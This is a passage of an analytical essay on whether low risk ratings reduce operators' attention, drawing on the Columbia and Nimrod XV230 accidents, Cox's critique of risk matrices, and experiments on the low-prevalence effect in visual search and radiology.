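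NASA reacted very differently in December 1988, when a large piece of debris hit the shuttle Atlantis on flight STS-27R. The next day, controllers had the crew inspect the heat shield with a camera on the robotic arm. Columbia carried no arm in 2003, so a full inspection of the wing would have required a spacewalk or images from outside the shuttle. The 1988 flight also came only two years after Challenger, when everyone at NASA had reason to be nervous. The contrast is consistent with the idea that a reassuring category weakened the response in 2003, but these other differences may also explain it.

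### Nimrod XV230: a hazard called tolerable

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked or overflowed into a compartment beside a fuel tank and ignited on a hot-air duct. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the summary of *The Nimrod Review* (2009), traced the danger to design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

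The Nimrod's safety case had recently given the Ministry of Defence a good opportunity to find the danger. A safety case is a document in which the people responsible for a system identify its hazards, assess them and show how they have dealt with them. The Nimrod's took nearly four years, ending in March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct, listed as H73, was both "Open" and "Unclassified".

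Unlike a low rating, the label "unclassified" should mean that somebody has to find out more about the hazard, as FERC's Category III does for dams. But Haddon-Cave found that BAE's managers deliberately kept the scale of the unfinished work from their customer, and that neither the ministry's project team nor QinetiQ, its independent adviser, read the reports carefully enough to notice. The project team then rated H73 "Tolerable", on grounds that Haddon-Cave called "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic".

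Haddon-Cave blamed this partly on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. The 30-year record was also poor evidence of safety, because the most likely source of the fuel was an overflow during air-to-air refuelling, and the permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a section of the hot-air ducting ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

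Unlike in the foam case, people here were confident before they rated the hazard, so the rating can't have caused their original confidence. It may still have prevented a later correction. Army Technology reported that George Baber, who had led the ministry's project team, told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the compartment "improbable" and that a higher grade would have warranted further action. Baber was explaining his own team's mistake, and nobody can check what the team would have done, but he was better placed than most to know what a higher grade would have required.

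### "Complacency" and hindsight

Haddon-Cave called the production of the safety case "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". Dekker would object at least to "complacency". In a 2004 article, *Human factors and folk models*, he and Erik Hollnagel argued that the word often relabels a failure without explaining it. Investigators infer complacency from a missed warning, then cite it as the reason the operators missed the warning.

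Hindsight makes this reasoning tempting. If Columbia had landed safely, its managers would have seemed sensible for not interrupting the mission over a few damaged tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the STS-112 strike a "strong signal" but acknowledged that it was speaking in retrospect. Even Rocha, who had pressed hard for pictures, wrote on 26 January that the last of the damage analyses showed no safety-of-flight issue, though he and other engineers still wanted the pictures. Calling the whole organisation complacent ignores the difference between these engineers and the managers who never asked how uncertain the analysis was.

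The objection also counts against the broader case about ratings, because the graded approach asks operators to look less at low-rated items. A critic who calls this complacency needs a standard for how much operators should have looked, one that people could have applied before the accident.

Such standards existed in both cases. NASA's specification prohibited the debris, and its analysts recommended classifying the foam loss as an anomaly three months before Columbia flew. The ministry's project team broke its own safety plan, and anyone who read BAE's reports in 2004 could have counted the unclassified hazards. Those criticisms would be valid even if both craft had returned safely. It is much harder to fault someone in 2002 for failing to see that foam could break a reinforced wing panel. For the same reason, it is more useful to ask what each person checked, and what the rules required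 them to check, than how complacent they were. Haddon-Cave rejected a coroner's charge that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety", and attributed the failures to structure, culture and procedure.

### Is the rating only a symptom?

Perhaps the category had very little effect. An organisation under pressure to fly on time has a reason to rate a problem as minor and a separate reason not to look at it closely. Low ratings and little scrutiny will then occur together even if nobody pays any attention to the rating.

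NASA was under that sort of pressure. In 2001 the International Space Station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA had to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. It promised to launch the station's Node 2 section on 19 February 2004. Managers thought the date realistic at first, but by the late summer of 2002 delays had left ten flights to prepare and launch in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. By December the schedule had no spare time left, and managers expected to be a month or two late.

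STS-113 also had to bring home a station crew close to its 180-day limit in orbit. If NASA had declared the October foam strike an In-Flight Anomaly, it would have had to resolve the problem, or prove it harmless, before that launch. NASA had declared an anomaly after each earlier bipod loss it noticed, and the foam was no safer in 2002. The obvious difference was the deadline. Dulac and colleagues cite the screensaver as an example of managers who said safety came first but showed employees that it didn't.

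The deadline can also explain the response to Columbia's foam strike. On 21 January Ham read the argument that had cleared STS-113 to fly and told Dittemore that the "rationale was lousy then and still is", so she plainly did not accept an argument just because a review had approved it. But she was concerned about whether the same argument would hold for the next launch, STS-114, because postponing it could delay Node 2. When she ended the requests for pictures, she worried that turning Columbia to face the cameras would interrupt its experiments. A manager with those priorities might have refused the pictures regardless of how the foam was categorized.

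At the STS-113 review, senior officials rejected the label "not a safety-of-flight issue" and insisted on the more serious "accepted risk". Engineers still didn't change the tank or update the hazard report, and within three months managers were again saying that foam was not a safety-of-flight issue. This suggests that the wording of a rating has little effect by itself. Classifying the foam loss as an anomaly might not have stopped the launches either, since NASA had flown with foam anomalies still open in 1992 and after 1997.

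This explanation has limits. NASA was calling foam a turnaround issue in 1990, eleven years before it adopted the Node 2 date, so that deadline can't have started the process. Other deadlines might have, since Feynman had already accused NASA of relaxing its criteria so that flights could leave on time. But constant pressure doesn't easily explain why foam became acceptable when it did. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took employees' accounts of the pressure more seriously than senior managers' denials, but still concluded only that the Node 2 deadline "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the two strikes.

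Ham also told her team that there was "not much we can do" about damage during the flight. Someone who believes that has little reason to look, whatever the rating or the schedule, so the belief could have led to the same refusal. It was doubtful, because the Board later worked out a rescue and repair plan that might have brought the crew home.

Pressure may also lead managers to choose a mild label, which may then make people who never felt the pressure less attentive. Readdy gave the pictures low priority because of a decision other people had made. The rule that kept STS-112 off the agenda worked in the same mechanical way. These two examples are the best evidence in the foam case that the category itself did some harm, and in both the harm came through rules and priorities. The evidence that the category changed how anyone interpreted the damage is weaker, since Schomburg and others had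 direct experience of earlier strikes and would probably have expected a shallow gouge even without the label.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to compare faults that look equally dangerous and that operators handle under equal pressure, but that have different ratings. If operators examine the low-rated faults less closely, the rating itself affects their attention and is not only a symptom. Accident reports rarely allow this comparison because they cover cases such as Columbia, Oroville or the Boeing 737 MAX, where a reassuring judgement turned out to be wrong. Investigators have little occasion to study the low-rated faults that operators kept watching and fixed in time.

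Inspection records could help show whether a lowered rating reduces attention, if they include dates and some measure of effort. If engineers were already spending less time on a problem before its downgrade, the rating probably followed their loss of interest. A sudden drop just afterwards, with no new deadline or budget cut, would suggest that the rating caused it. Regulators also sometimes redraw the boundaries of a scale, which moves some items into a lower category even though neither the items nor the schedule has changed. In a laboratory, researchers can assign ratings at random, so that neither pressure nor earlier confidence affects them.

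## The view that the categories are too coarse

People who hold this view object that "low" covers hazards of such different sizes that no single response suits them all. An operator could read a rating carefully, act on it sensibly and still watch the wrong part, because the rating left out something the operator needed to know. People can hold this view without believing that low ratings make anyone complacent.

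President Kennedy met a version of this problem in 1961, when he asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the chiefs privately put the chance of overthrowing Castro at about 30%, but wrote only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable. He could not have worked out the chiefs' estimate from the phrase, however closely he read it.

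### How a risk matrix works

Most of the argument concerns the risk matrix, a table with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, like the grid that the independent team used at Oroville. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, the bands on each axis can be words, such as "remote", or numerical ranges, such as one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 a year. Each cell carries a label, a score or a priority. In the usual procedure, as Wall (2011) describes it in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, experts pick a likelihood band and a severity band for each hazard, and the cell where the two meet gives the rating.

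Some matrices calculate a score from the ranks of the likelihood and severity bands. In a US Army example that Wall reproduces, the score is 0.4 times the likelihood rank (1 to 5) plus 0.6 times the severity rank (1 to 4). A catastrophe that almost never happens and a marginal loss that is highly likely both score 2.8, and both cells are yellow. Ranks only give an order, so sums and products of them have no clear meaning. An article published by Wolters Kluwer makes this objection to a matrix in British aviation guidance, whose scores imply that a remote, hazardous event is exactly twice as risky as an improbable, major one.

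These ratings can directly affect how closely people look at equipment. The American Petroleum Institute recommends risk matrices for deciding which equipment to inspect and when, according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of a paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel.

### Cox's results

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made the main mathematical case against risk matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He defined risk as likelihood multiplied by severity and asked how well the colours of a matrix correspond to it.

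The smallest useful risk matrix has two rows and two columns. If likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 with a cut-off at 0.5, a hazard above both cut-offs is rated high, a hazard below both is rated low, and any other hazard is rated medium. A pump with a likelihood of failure of 0.49 and a severity of 0.49 is therefore rated low, while a warning lamp with a likelihood of 0.51 and a severity of 0.02 is rated medium.

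| | Likelihood | Severity | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.24 | Low |
| Lamp | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Medium |

The pump's risk is about 24 times the lamp's, but the pump has the lower rating. An operator who trusts the matrix will watch the lamp more closely. If severity is treated as the harm from a miss, the signal detection rule for reporting trouble implies that the operator should require about 23 times as much evidence before reporting the lamp as before reporting the pump.

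The ratings are also sensitive to the cut-offs. If the designers move both from 0.5 to 0.48, the pump's rating changes from low to high, while the lamp's stays at medium. JPT's summary describes the same sensitivity in larger matrices, where a small change in the ranges can greatly change which risks come first.

To see how often this happens, suppose likelihood and severity are independent and all values from 0 to 1 are equally common. The two-by-two matrix then sorts two randomly drawn hazards as follows.

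| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| One high and one low, so the order must be right | 12.5% |
| Same rating, so the matrix gives no order | 37.5% |
| Different ratings, in the right order by luck of the draw | 45.2% |
| Different ratings, in the wrong order | 4.8% |

Cox's best-known figure is that typical matrices can "correctly and unambiguously" compare fewer than 10% of random pairs. The problem is less severe than this suggests, because the figure includes only comparisons like those in the top row, where the ratings guarantee the order. In this example, when the matrix gives an order, it is right 92% of the time. Ties are the bigger loss, because the ratings then give an operator no help in choosing between the two.

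Cox's more serious result concerns hazards whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. In one example, the two always add up to 0.75, and the matrix rates a hazard low if both are below 0.5 and medium if either is above 0.5. For a low-rated hazard, both values must also be above 0.25, so the risk, which is their product, is between 0.125 and 0.141. For a medium-rated hazard, one value is above 0.5 and the other is below 0.25, so the risk is less than 0.125. Every low-rated hazard is therefore a bigger risk than every medium-rated one. Someone who chose at random would do better than someone who followed the ratings, and Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

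Engineers should expect this pattern, at least in a weaker form, because they work hardest to make the worst failures rare. The FAA's limits require a catastrophic failure condition to be 10,000 times rarer than a major one. The deadliest failure modes at Oroville also followed the pattern.

Adding more cells doesn't fully solve the problem. Hazards of equal risk lie on a sloping curve, because higher likelihood offsets lower severity, but cell edges are horizontal and vertical. Wherever two differently rated cells share an edge, an equal-risk curve crosses it, so some points in the lower-rated cell are riskier than some points in the higher-rated one. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that a matrix therefore needs a middle category if every hazard in its worst category is to be riskier than every hazard in its best.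 A grid that sorts hazards only into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" can't achieve this, however small its cells are.

### A test on real hazards

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for Cox's problem in a matrix of 12 infections that tainted blood could spread, using mostly Canadian data on how common each was among donors. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), a condition under which the problem can arise. The infections that their matrix rated low ranged in risk from 0.003 to 3, a factor of 1,000.

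But the matrix didn't put any of the 12 real hazards in the wrong order. The researchers found reversals only after they added four invented hazards, derived from a curve fitted to the real ones. The matrix rated two of the invented hazards, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, as medium, but rated a real virus with a risk of 3 as low. This was an easy test, since the researchers assigned the severity scores themselves, in powers of ten that matched the columns of the matrix. They concluded that people should use matrices to inform decisions but not to make them.

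Risk ratings therefore seem to group unlike hazards together more often than they reverse their order. The differences within a group can be extreme at the top of a scale. JPT's article describes a matrix that calls any loss above $20 million "catastrophic", the same as a $50 billion loss on the scale of BP's Macondo oil well blowout. At the bottom, a stated upper limit helps. Green findings at nuclear plants vary, but none exceeds the limit for green if its risk is estimated correctly.

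### What else a category leaves out

A category does not show how uncertain the estimate behind it is. Suppose an engineer rates two valves low, with a best estimate for each of one failure in 10,000 years. The first estimate is based on thousands of test records, while the second is a guess, and the engineer thinks the true rate is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. The average of those two rates is about one in 2,000, five times the best estimate, so the untested valve deserves more attention. FERC's Category III covers the extreme case, where a team knows too little to decide, but a team that knows slightly more can choose an ordinary category, which does not record its doubt.

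The age of a rating can matter as much. A dam rated low-hazard before houses were built below it has the same label as one rated low-hazard last month.

Many ratings also depend on a single assumption. After the October 2002 foam loss, NASA justified flying again partly with a false claim about the ramp's design, but someone who saw only the rating "not a safety-of-flight issue" had no reason to check that claim.

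Risk categories also can't be added together. If a plant has 1,000 independent valves and each has a one in 10,000 chance of failing this year, the chance that at least one fails is almost 10%, even though every valve is low-risk. The international standard on risk assessment that Vatanpour and colleagues quote lists this among the limits of risk matrices. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) describes a related problem with ranking hazards one at a time. If the two repairs at the top of a list protect against the same flood, doing both may achieve little more than doing one, and the money for the second might be better spent on something further down.

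Replacing "low" with "one in 10,000" would still not show the operator how old the estimate is or what assumption it depends on. Critics of coarse categories are therefore asking for two changes, a finer scale and a fuller record, and an organisation could make either without the other.

### In defence of categories

Defenders of the categories reply that numbers can imply more knowledge than anyone has. Friedman and colleagues cite Mark Lowenthal, author of a leading textbook on intelligence analysis, who asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance beyond the analyst's greater conviction. The NASA safety office's mistaken 99% estimate for the shuttle's foam is a more serious example. Calling a foam loss "unlikely" would also have been wrong, but it would have sounded less like a measurement.

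Rare failures make this harder because there are too few of them to estimate a frequency. Wall accepts that data may be scarce but doesn't think categories solve the problem, since experts who can't judge a probability reliably can't reliably choose its band either. He would have them help build a model instead. His example is a simulation of earthquake costs over 20 years, which combines geologists' estimates of the frequency and strength of earthquakes with engineers' estimates of the damage. This is a good use of experts where such models exist, but it is less help to an inspector who has to decide the same day whether a damp patch matters.

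The other attraction of matrices is speed; according to the standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote, they rank risks rapidly. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk-management practitioner, also values them for keeping a workshop on track and prompting discussion, which can be more useful than the rating itself. In a later reply to critics, he objects that they study poorly defined matrices in isolation from the information people put into them. This is fair about some of the worst examples, but the geometry applies to well-designed matrices too.

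The critics disagree about the remedy. Cox recommended caution and a careful explanation of the judgements behind each rating. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems and would replace matrices entirely with fully quantitative methods. Neither side has much evidence about results in practice. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel couldn't find a published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

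### Categories against numbers

The largest comparison comes from forecasting. Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 numerical forecasts of political events from a tournament and coarsened them into a few categories. Two categories correspond to phrases such as "we judge", three to levels of confidence, and seven to the official vocabulary of US intelligence analysts. Coarsening consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the loss wasn't confined to extreme probabilities or short-term questions. The forecasters' numbers, though subjective, therefore contained information that was lost in the coarsening. But the forecasts were about questions such as who would win an election, so the result may not extend to failures with a chance of one in a million. The study also measured only how accurate the forecasts were, not how people would act on them.

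*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments in which 2,699 members of the British public compared flood risks on scales where each step meant a fivefold increase. In the first experiment, people given a standard matrix scored 7.6 out of 18 on the harder questions and people given a short paragraph of text scored 7.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

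In the second, the researchers labelled the steps 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for some people and 1, 5, 25, 125, 625 for others, and told both groups that each step was a fivefold increase. The average score was 7.6 with the plain labels and 10.4 with the proportional ones. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could almost read off the proportional labels, but the advantage remained when the researchers excluded those questions. The participants were making a real effort and still misread the plain scale, as critics of coarse categories would predict. Even with the better labels, they got more than 40% of the questions wrong. The UK government used a design from this research, with larger cells for larger risks, in its 2020 National Risk Register, according to the Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?*.

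### Would finer ratings restore attention?

If coarse categories are the problem, operators who get finer ratings should start to look harder at the more dangerous items that used to be rated "low". If the problem is that a low rating reassures operators, finer ratings won't help much, because an operator who learns that a part is at the upper end of "low" is still being told that its risk is low.

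The study that comes closest to testing this view is about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. Timmons and Lunn (2023), in *Using information provision and interactive risk maps to motivate testing for radon*, randomly assigned 1,700 adults in Ireland to different maps of local risk. Some maps used only words, such as "high risk", and others gave frequencies, such as one home in five. Some had two categories, "high" and "lower", and others added "moderate" between them.

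People who saw frequencies thought their own homes were more likely to have high radon levels, and were more willing to test for radon. The frequencies raised perceived likelihood even in areas without a high rating, where an accurate number might have reassured people. The extra category also raised perceived likelihood, mainly among people in moderate-risk areas, which the two-category map labelled "lower" risk. The extra category's effect on willingness to test was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for social and demographic differences.

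Both sides can cite these results as support. The new maps gave people more information, but they also removed a reassuring word, and "moderate" may worry people whatever level of risk it refers to. The study also measured what householders said they would do. Saying that you would order a test is much easier than finding a crack, so the results may not show how well operators would inspect.

A better experiment would keep the word "low" and change only the detail. Researchers could give four groups of inspectors the same parts, with the same hidden faults. One group would see no rating, one would see only "low", one would see "low" with a grade that accurately tracked the danger, and one would see "low" with a random grade, in case extra detail makes people look harder even when it is uninformative. If accurate grades raised detection of the more dangerous faults to the level of the group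 with no rating, without a general rise in false alarms, coarseness would be the better explanation. If inspectors with accurate grades missed about as many of those faults as inspectors who saw only "low", and both groups missed more than the group with no rating, the word itself would be causing the extra misses.

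## Experiments on whether people miss more when told to expect little

Psychologists have often run parts of such an experiment, mostly with X-rays or letters on a screen instead of machine components. To judge their results, we need to know how many targets a sensible person would miss after learning, correctly, that targets are rare.

### How many misses are reasonable

Here *d′*, which Scurich and colleagues used for passenger risk scores, is the gap between the average evidence when a target is present and when it is absent. The criterion, now written *c*, is measured from the midpoint between those averages, in standard deviations. If both kinds of error cost the same, the best criterion is

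*c* = ln((1 − *p*) / *p*) / *d′*

where *p* is the share of cases that contain a target. This is the earlier rule for reporting trouble in another form. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of *L* at the criterion is *d′* × *c*, so we can set that equal to the logarithm of (1 − *p*) / *p* and divide by *d′*. If a miss costs *k* times as much as a false alarm, we subtract ln *k* before dividing.

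The table shows the best criterion for someone with a *d′* of 2.

| Cases with a target | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best criterion | Targets reported | False alarms among other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 | 1.1 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 84% | 16% |

In the second row, an ideal observer misses nine targets out of ten and makes about 0.95 errors per 100 cases. Someone who never looks and always answers "nothing there" makes exactly 1. When targets are this rare and both kinds of error are equally serious, looking barely reduces the number of errors. In the last row, which has the same figures as the earlier example, a miss is serious enough to exactly offset the rarity of targets.

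An operator who misses most of the faults in low-rated parts may therefore have understood the rating correctly and misjudged only how serious a miss would be. If the rating is wrong and half the cases contain a target, an operator using the criterion in the second row will miss 45 of the 50 targets in every 100 cases.

### When targets really are rare

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared in a visual search task. People missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, a pattern called the prevalence effect. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*).

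Misses rose from 7% when half the displays contained a target to 30% when 1% did, a smaller rise than would be optimal if misses and false alarms were equally bad. If the searchers had no bias at 50%, a miss rate of 7% implies a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 2.95, and the best criterion at 1% would then miss 53% of targets. Missing 30% is consistent with treating a miss as about six times as bad as a false alarm. The calculation is rough because it assumes that people searched every display completely.

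Professionals show the effect too. Wolfe and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 US screeners at the end of their training. The screeners searched simulated bags in three blocks where at most 5% contained a threat, then in a fourth where half did, and found a larger share of the threats in the fourth. Only the fourth block included feedback, and the screeners had had more practice by then, so prevalence may not explain all of the improvement.

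*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the best summary of this research. It combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with targets in 1–30% of cases and one with targets in 40–60%. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was 1.80 standard deviations stricter (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). If criteria follow a bell curve, the average person in the rare-target condition demanded more evidence than about 96% of people in the other condition. Sensitivity (*d′*), the ability to tell targets from non-targets, differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

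The true shift may be smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which would happen if striking results were more likely to be published. Caruso and colleagues also could get usable data for fewer than half of the about 140 eligible comparisons they found. Still, they estimated that in 95% of future studies, the criterion would be between 0.1 and 3.5 standard deviations stricter when targets are rare. They found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

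Researchers calculate the criterion from final answers, so it can't show whether people search less or just become less willing to say yes. Someone who stops searching early and someone who looks at the target and rejects it give the same wrong answer. Peltier and Becker used eye tracking to separate the two cases. When 10% of displays contained a target, 76% of misses happened because the person never looked at the target.

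Early stopping can't be the whole explanation, though. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which some people watched letters drift across a screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key whenever they saw the target, while others searched still displays. The drifting display never stopped, so people couldn't end a search by answering "absent". They still missed a larger share of targets when the target appeared in 10% of the six-second periods than when it appeared in 40%, and the difference was about as large as with still displays. This task is closer to watching instruments in a control room than most search experiments are.

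### What feedback does

Most laboratories tell people after every trial whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted by almost one standard deviation more in studies with this feedback than in studies without it. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect no target.

Without feedback, the prevalence effect can reverse. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) followed up an experiment by David Levari and others in which people sorted simple items one at a time. When one category became rare, people broadened it to include items they had previously left out. An inspector at a well-run plant might start to write up smaller faults once the larger ones have gone. Caruso and colleagues describe later experiments on spotting road hazards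 and diseased blood cells, in which removing feedback eliminated the prevalence effect but didn't reverse it.

Inspectors rarely find out which faults they missed, so the standard laboratory result probably overstates how far their criterion shifts. But they do find out that nothing has failed, and they may take that as confirmation that the risk is low, as NASA did with the shuttle's safe landings. It isn't clear which laboratory condition is most like working at a dam for ten years without a failure.

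The best evidence from real work comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a 14-radiologist practice. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later read the same set in a session where half the cases had cancer. The practice missed 30% of the cancers during normal work, while the six missed 12% in the later session. Part of this difference may have another explanation, because the six knew that they were in a study and that no patient would come back for unnecessary tests, so they had less reason to hold back from flagging a case.

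*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013) found the reverse in radiologists. Ten radiologists looked for three kinds of lesion, whose frequencies ranged from 2% to 40%, and missed the most common kind most often. Novices missed all three about equally. A study of ten experts and three kinds of lesion is too small to overturn the general finding, but expertise may sometimes help people avoid missing rare targets.

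### Being told that targets are rare

All these people learned how rare targets were by searching. An engineer who reads "low" on a form may have no such experience. To test the effect of the label alone, researchers have to show people the same cases and change only what they tell them.

Reed, Ryan and colleagues (2011) tested this with 22 experienced radiologists in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*. Each radiologist read the same 30 chest X-rays twice, and 15 of the 30 were abnormal. The researchers told one group to expect 9 abnormal X-rays in one reading and 15 in the other. They told a second group to expect 15 in one reading and 22 in the other. They told a third group to expect 15 in one reading and gave no number for the other.

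The stated number had no significant effect on accuracy. This result alone is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers measured how well readers separate abnormal images from normal ones across all possible criteria, and a reader who only became stricter about calling images abnormal would score the same. But the researchers had also predicted that readers would miss more lesions when the stated number was low, and Health Imaging's *Radiology* quotes them as saying that the results did not support that prediction.

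The radiologists did look longer when they expected more of the images to be abnormal. Fanshawe (2015), in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, compiled viewing times for normal images from this study and a similar one by Reed's team. Radiologists spent 8 to 10 seconds on an image when they expected 30% of the set to be abnormal, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 73%.

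Fanshawe worked out when a rational searcher should stop. Suppose the chance of a target is *p* at the start, and the searcher has checked a share *s* of the places where it could be without finding it. If the searcher never overlooks a target in a place already checked, the remaining chance is

(1 − *s*)*p* / (1 − *sp*)

Someone who stops searching when the chance that a target is present falls to 5% has to search about 95% of the places if the initial chance, *p*, is 50%, but only 53% if *p* is 10%. If *p* is 1%, the chance is already below 5%, so the searcher won't look at all. An inspector who follows this rule can therefore search less, or not at all, after a low risk rating without being careless.

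Fanshawe estimated that a stopping point just under 20% fitted the radiologists' times. On that estimate, they searched almost the whole image when they expected 73% of images to be abnormal, and only about half when they expected 30%. But if they had left half of each image unexamined, they should have missed many more lesions, and Reed and colleagues found no such rise. The radiologists may have spent most of the extra seconds rechecking places they had already searched. The model also doesn't include peripheral vision, which lets an expert take in much of a chest X-ray without looking directly at each part.

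A later experiment also found that people put in less effort when they expected little. In *Does Expectation of Abnormality Affect the Search Pattern of Radiologists* (2017), Littlefair, Brennan and colleagues gave 17 experienced radiologists different clinical information about the same 57 chest X-rays, 10 of which were abnormal. When the information led them to expect few abnormal images rather than many, the radiologists spent less time searching and less time looking at the lesions they correctly identified. Littlefair and colleagues had previously found that a high expectation produced more false alarms without changing the share of lesions found.

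Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues (2016) came closest to testing the effect of a label, in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*. Thirteen trainee radiologists watched ten 30-second videos of the inside of the colon, five of which contained a polyp, and clicked when they saw one. They watched the same ten videos three times without knowing that they were the same. Before each viewing, the researchers told them that the videos came from a population in which 20%, 50% or 80% of cases were abnormal.

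| | Told 20% | Told 50% | Told 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps found | 46 of 65 (71%) | 55 of 64 (86%) | 49 of 65 (75%) |
| Polyp-free viewings with a false alarm | 28% | 40% | 40% |
| Average clicks per video | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Typical time to look at a polyp after it appeared | 0.45 s | 0.52 s | 0.52 s |
| Eye movements following an object, per second, with no polyp on screen | 2.69 | 2.67 | 2.71 |

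The researchers had chosen three main outcomes in advance: the number of clicks, the time to look at a polyp and the rate of eye movements when no polyp was visible. None differed significantly. The drop in polyps found, from 86% to 71%, was statistically significant, but it was one of several secondary outcomes, and the researchers didn't correct for testing several. Trainees who expected 80% also found fewer polyps than those who expected 50%, although that difference could be due to chance. Almost everyone found the polyps in three videos, so the differences come mainly from the other two. Fanshawe and colleagues called this weak evidence, which seems right.

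I would not read these nulls as proof that labels are harmless, and the formula for *c* helps to show why.

For someone with a *d′* of 2 who believes the stated prevalence, lowering it from 50% to 20% should reduce the share of targets found from 84% to 62%, and lowering it from 50% to 30% should reduce that share to 72%. Studies with 13 or 22 readers could easily fail to detect part of a change that size. A rating such as "clearly negligible" is also far more extreme than "20%". *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (Tai, Grange and Honey, 2026) cites an experiment in which telling people to expect very few targets, such as 3%, did increase misses.

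The videos also ran at a fixed speed, so the trainees couldn't save time by stopping early. When people can stop early, a few words of instruction can have a large effect. In *Great expectations*, Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021) gave students up to 15 seconds per display to find T shapes among similar shapes. Every display contained one or two of these targets. The researchers told 45 students this, and told 39 others that they would find "0, 1, or 2 targets".

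When a display had a single faint target, students who thought there might be none found it 70% of the time, and the others found it 83% of the time. When they missed it, the first group gave up after 9.4 seconds on average and the second after 13.7. The gap lasted from the start through all 297 displays. Nobody received feedback after the practice trials, so students who gave up early could not learn that they had missed a target.

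The comparison is unusual, so this evidence that a low expectation can sustain itself may be weaker than it looks. Students who knew that every display had a target also knew that stopping without finding one was always a mistake. A low risk rating replaces one uncertain expectation with another rather than removing such a guarantee. The researchers also tested the two groups one after the other instead of assigning students at random.

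### Experience against instructions

When what people are told to expect conflicts with their experience, experience usually has more influence. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes two sets of experiments, by Ishibashi and colleagues and by Lau and Huang, in which cues about how likely a target was on each trial did not significantly change the prevalence effect. Searchers relied on how often they had been finding targets. Tai and colleagues describe another experiment in which people who were used to rare targets searched for longer when told to expect many, but still missed more targets.

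Of the experiments in this research, Tai and colleagues' comes closest to testing a downgraded risk rating. In it, 48 students had to remove explosive cylinders from virtual burning buildings and leave similar harmless ones. Half trained with about six explosive cylinders per building and half with about two. Before the test, the researchers truthfully told each student whether to expect more, far fewer or a similar number.

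Students who had trained with six dangerous cylinders and were then told, accurately, to expect far fewer still removed more harmless cylinders than students who had trained with two all along. Misses were rare in every group, so the experiment can't show whether lowering the stated risk increases them. Each group had only 12 students, and they had good reason to stay cautious because removing a harmless cylinder had little downside except lost time.

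### When each item has its own category

People who are given a statement about a whole set must still judge each case for themselves. Most engineering ratings apply to a particular part or failure, so they give the operator an answer for that case.

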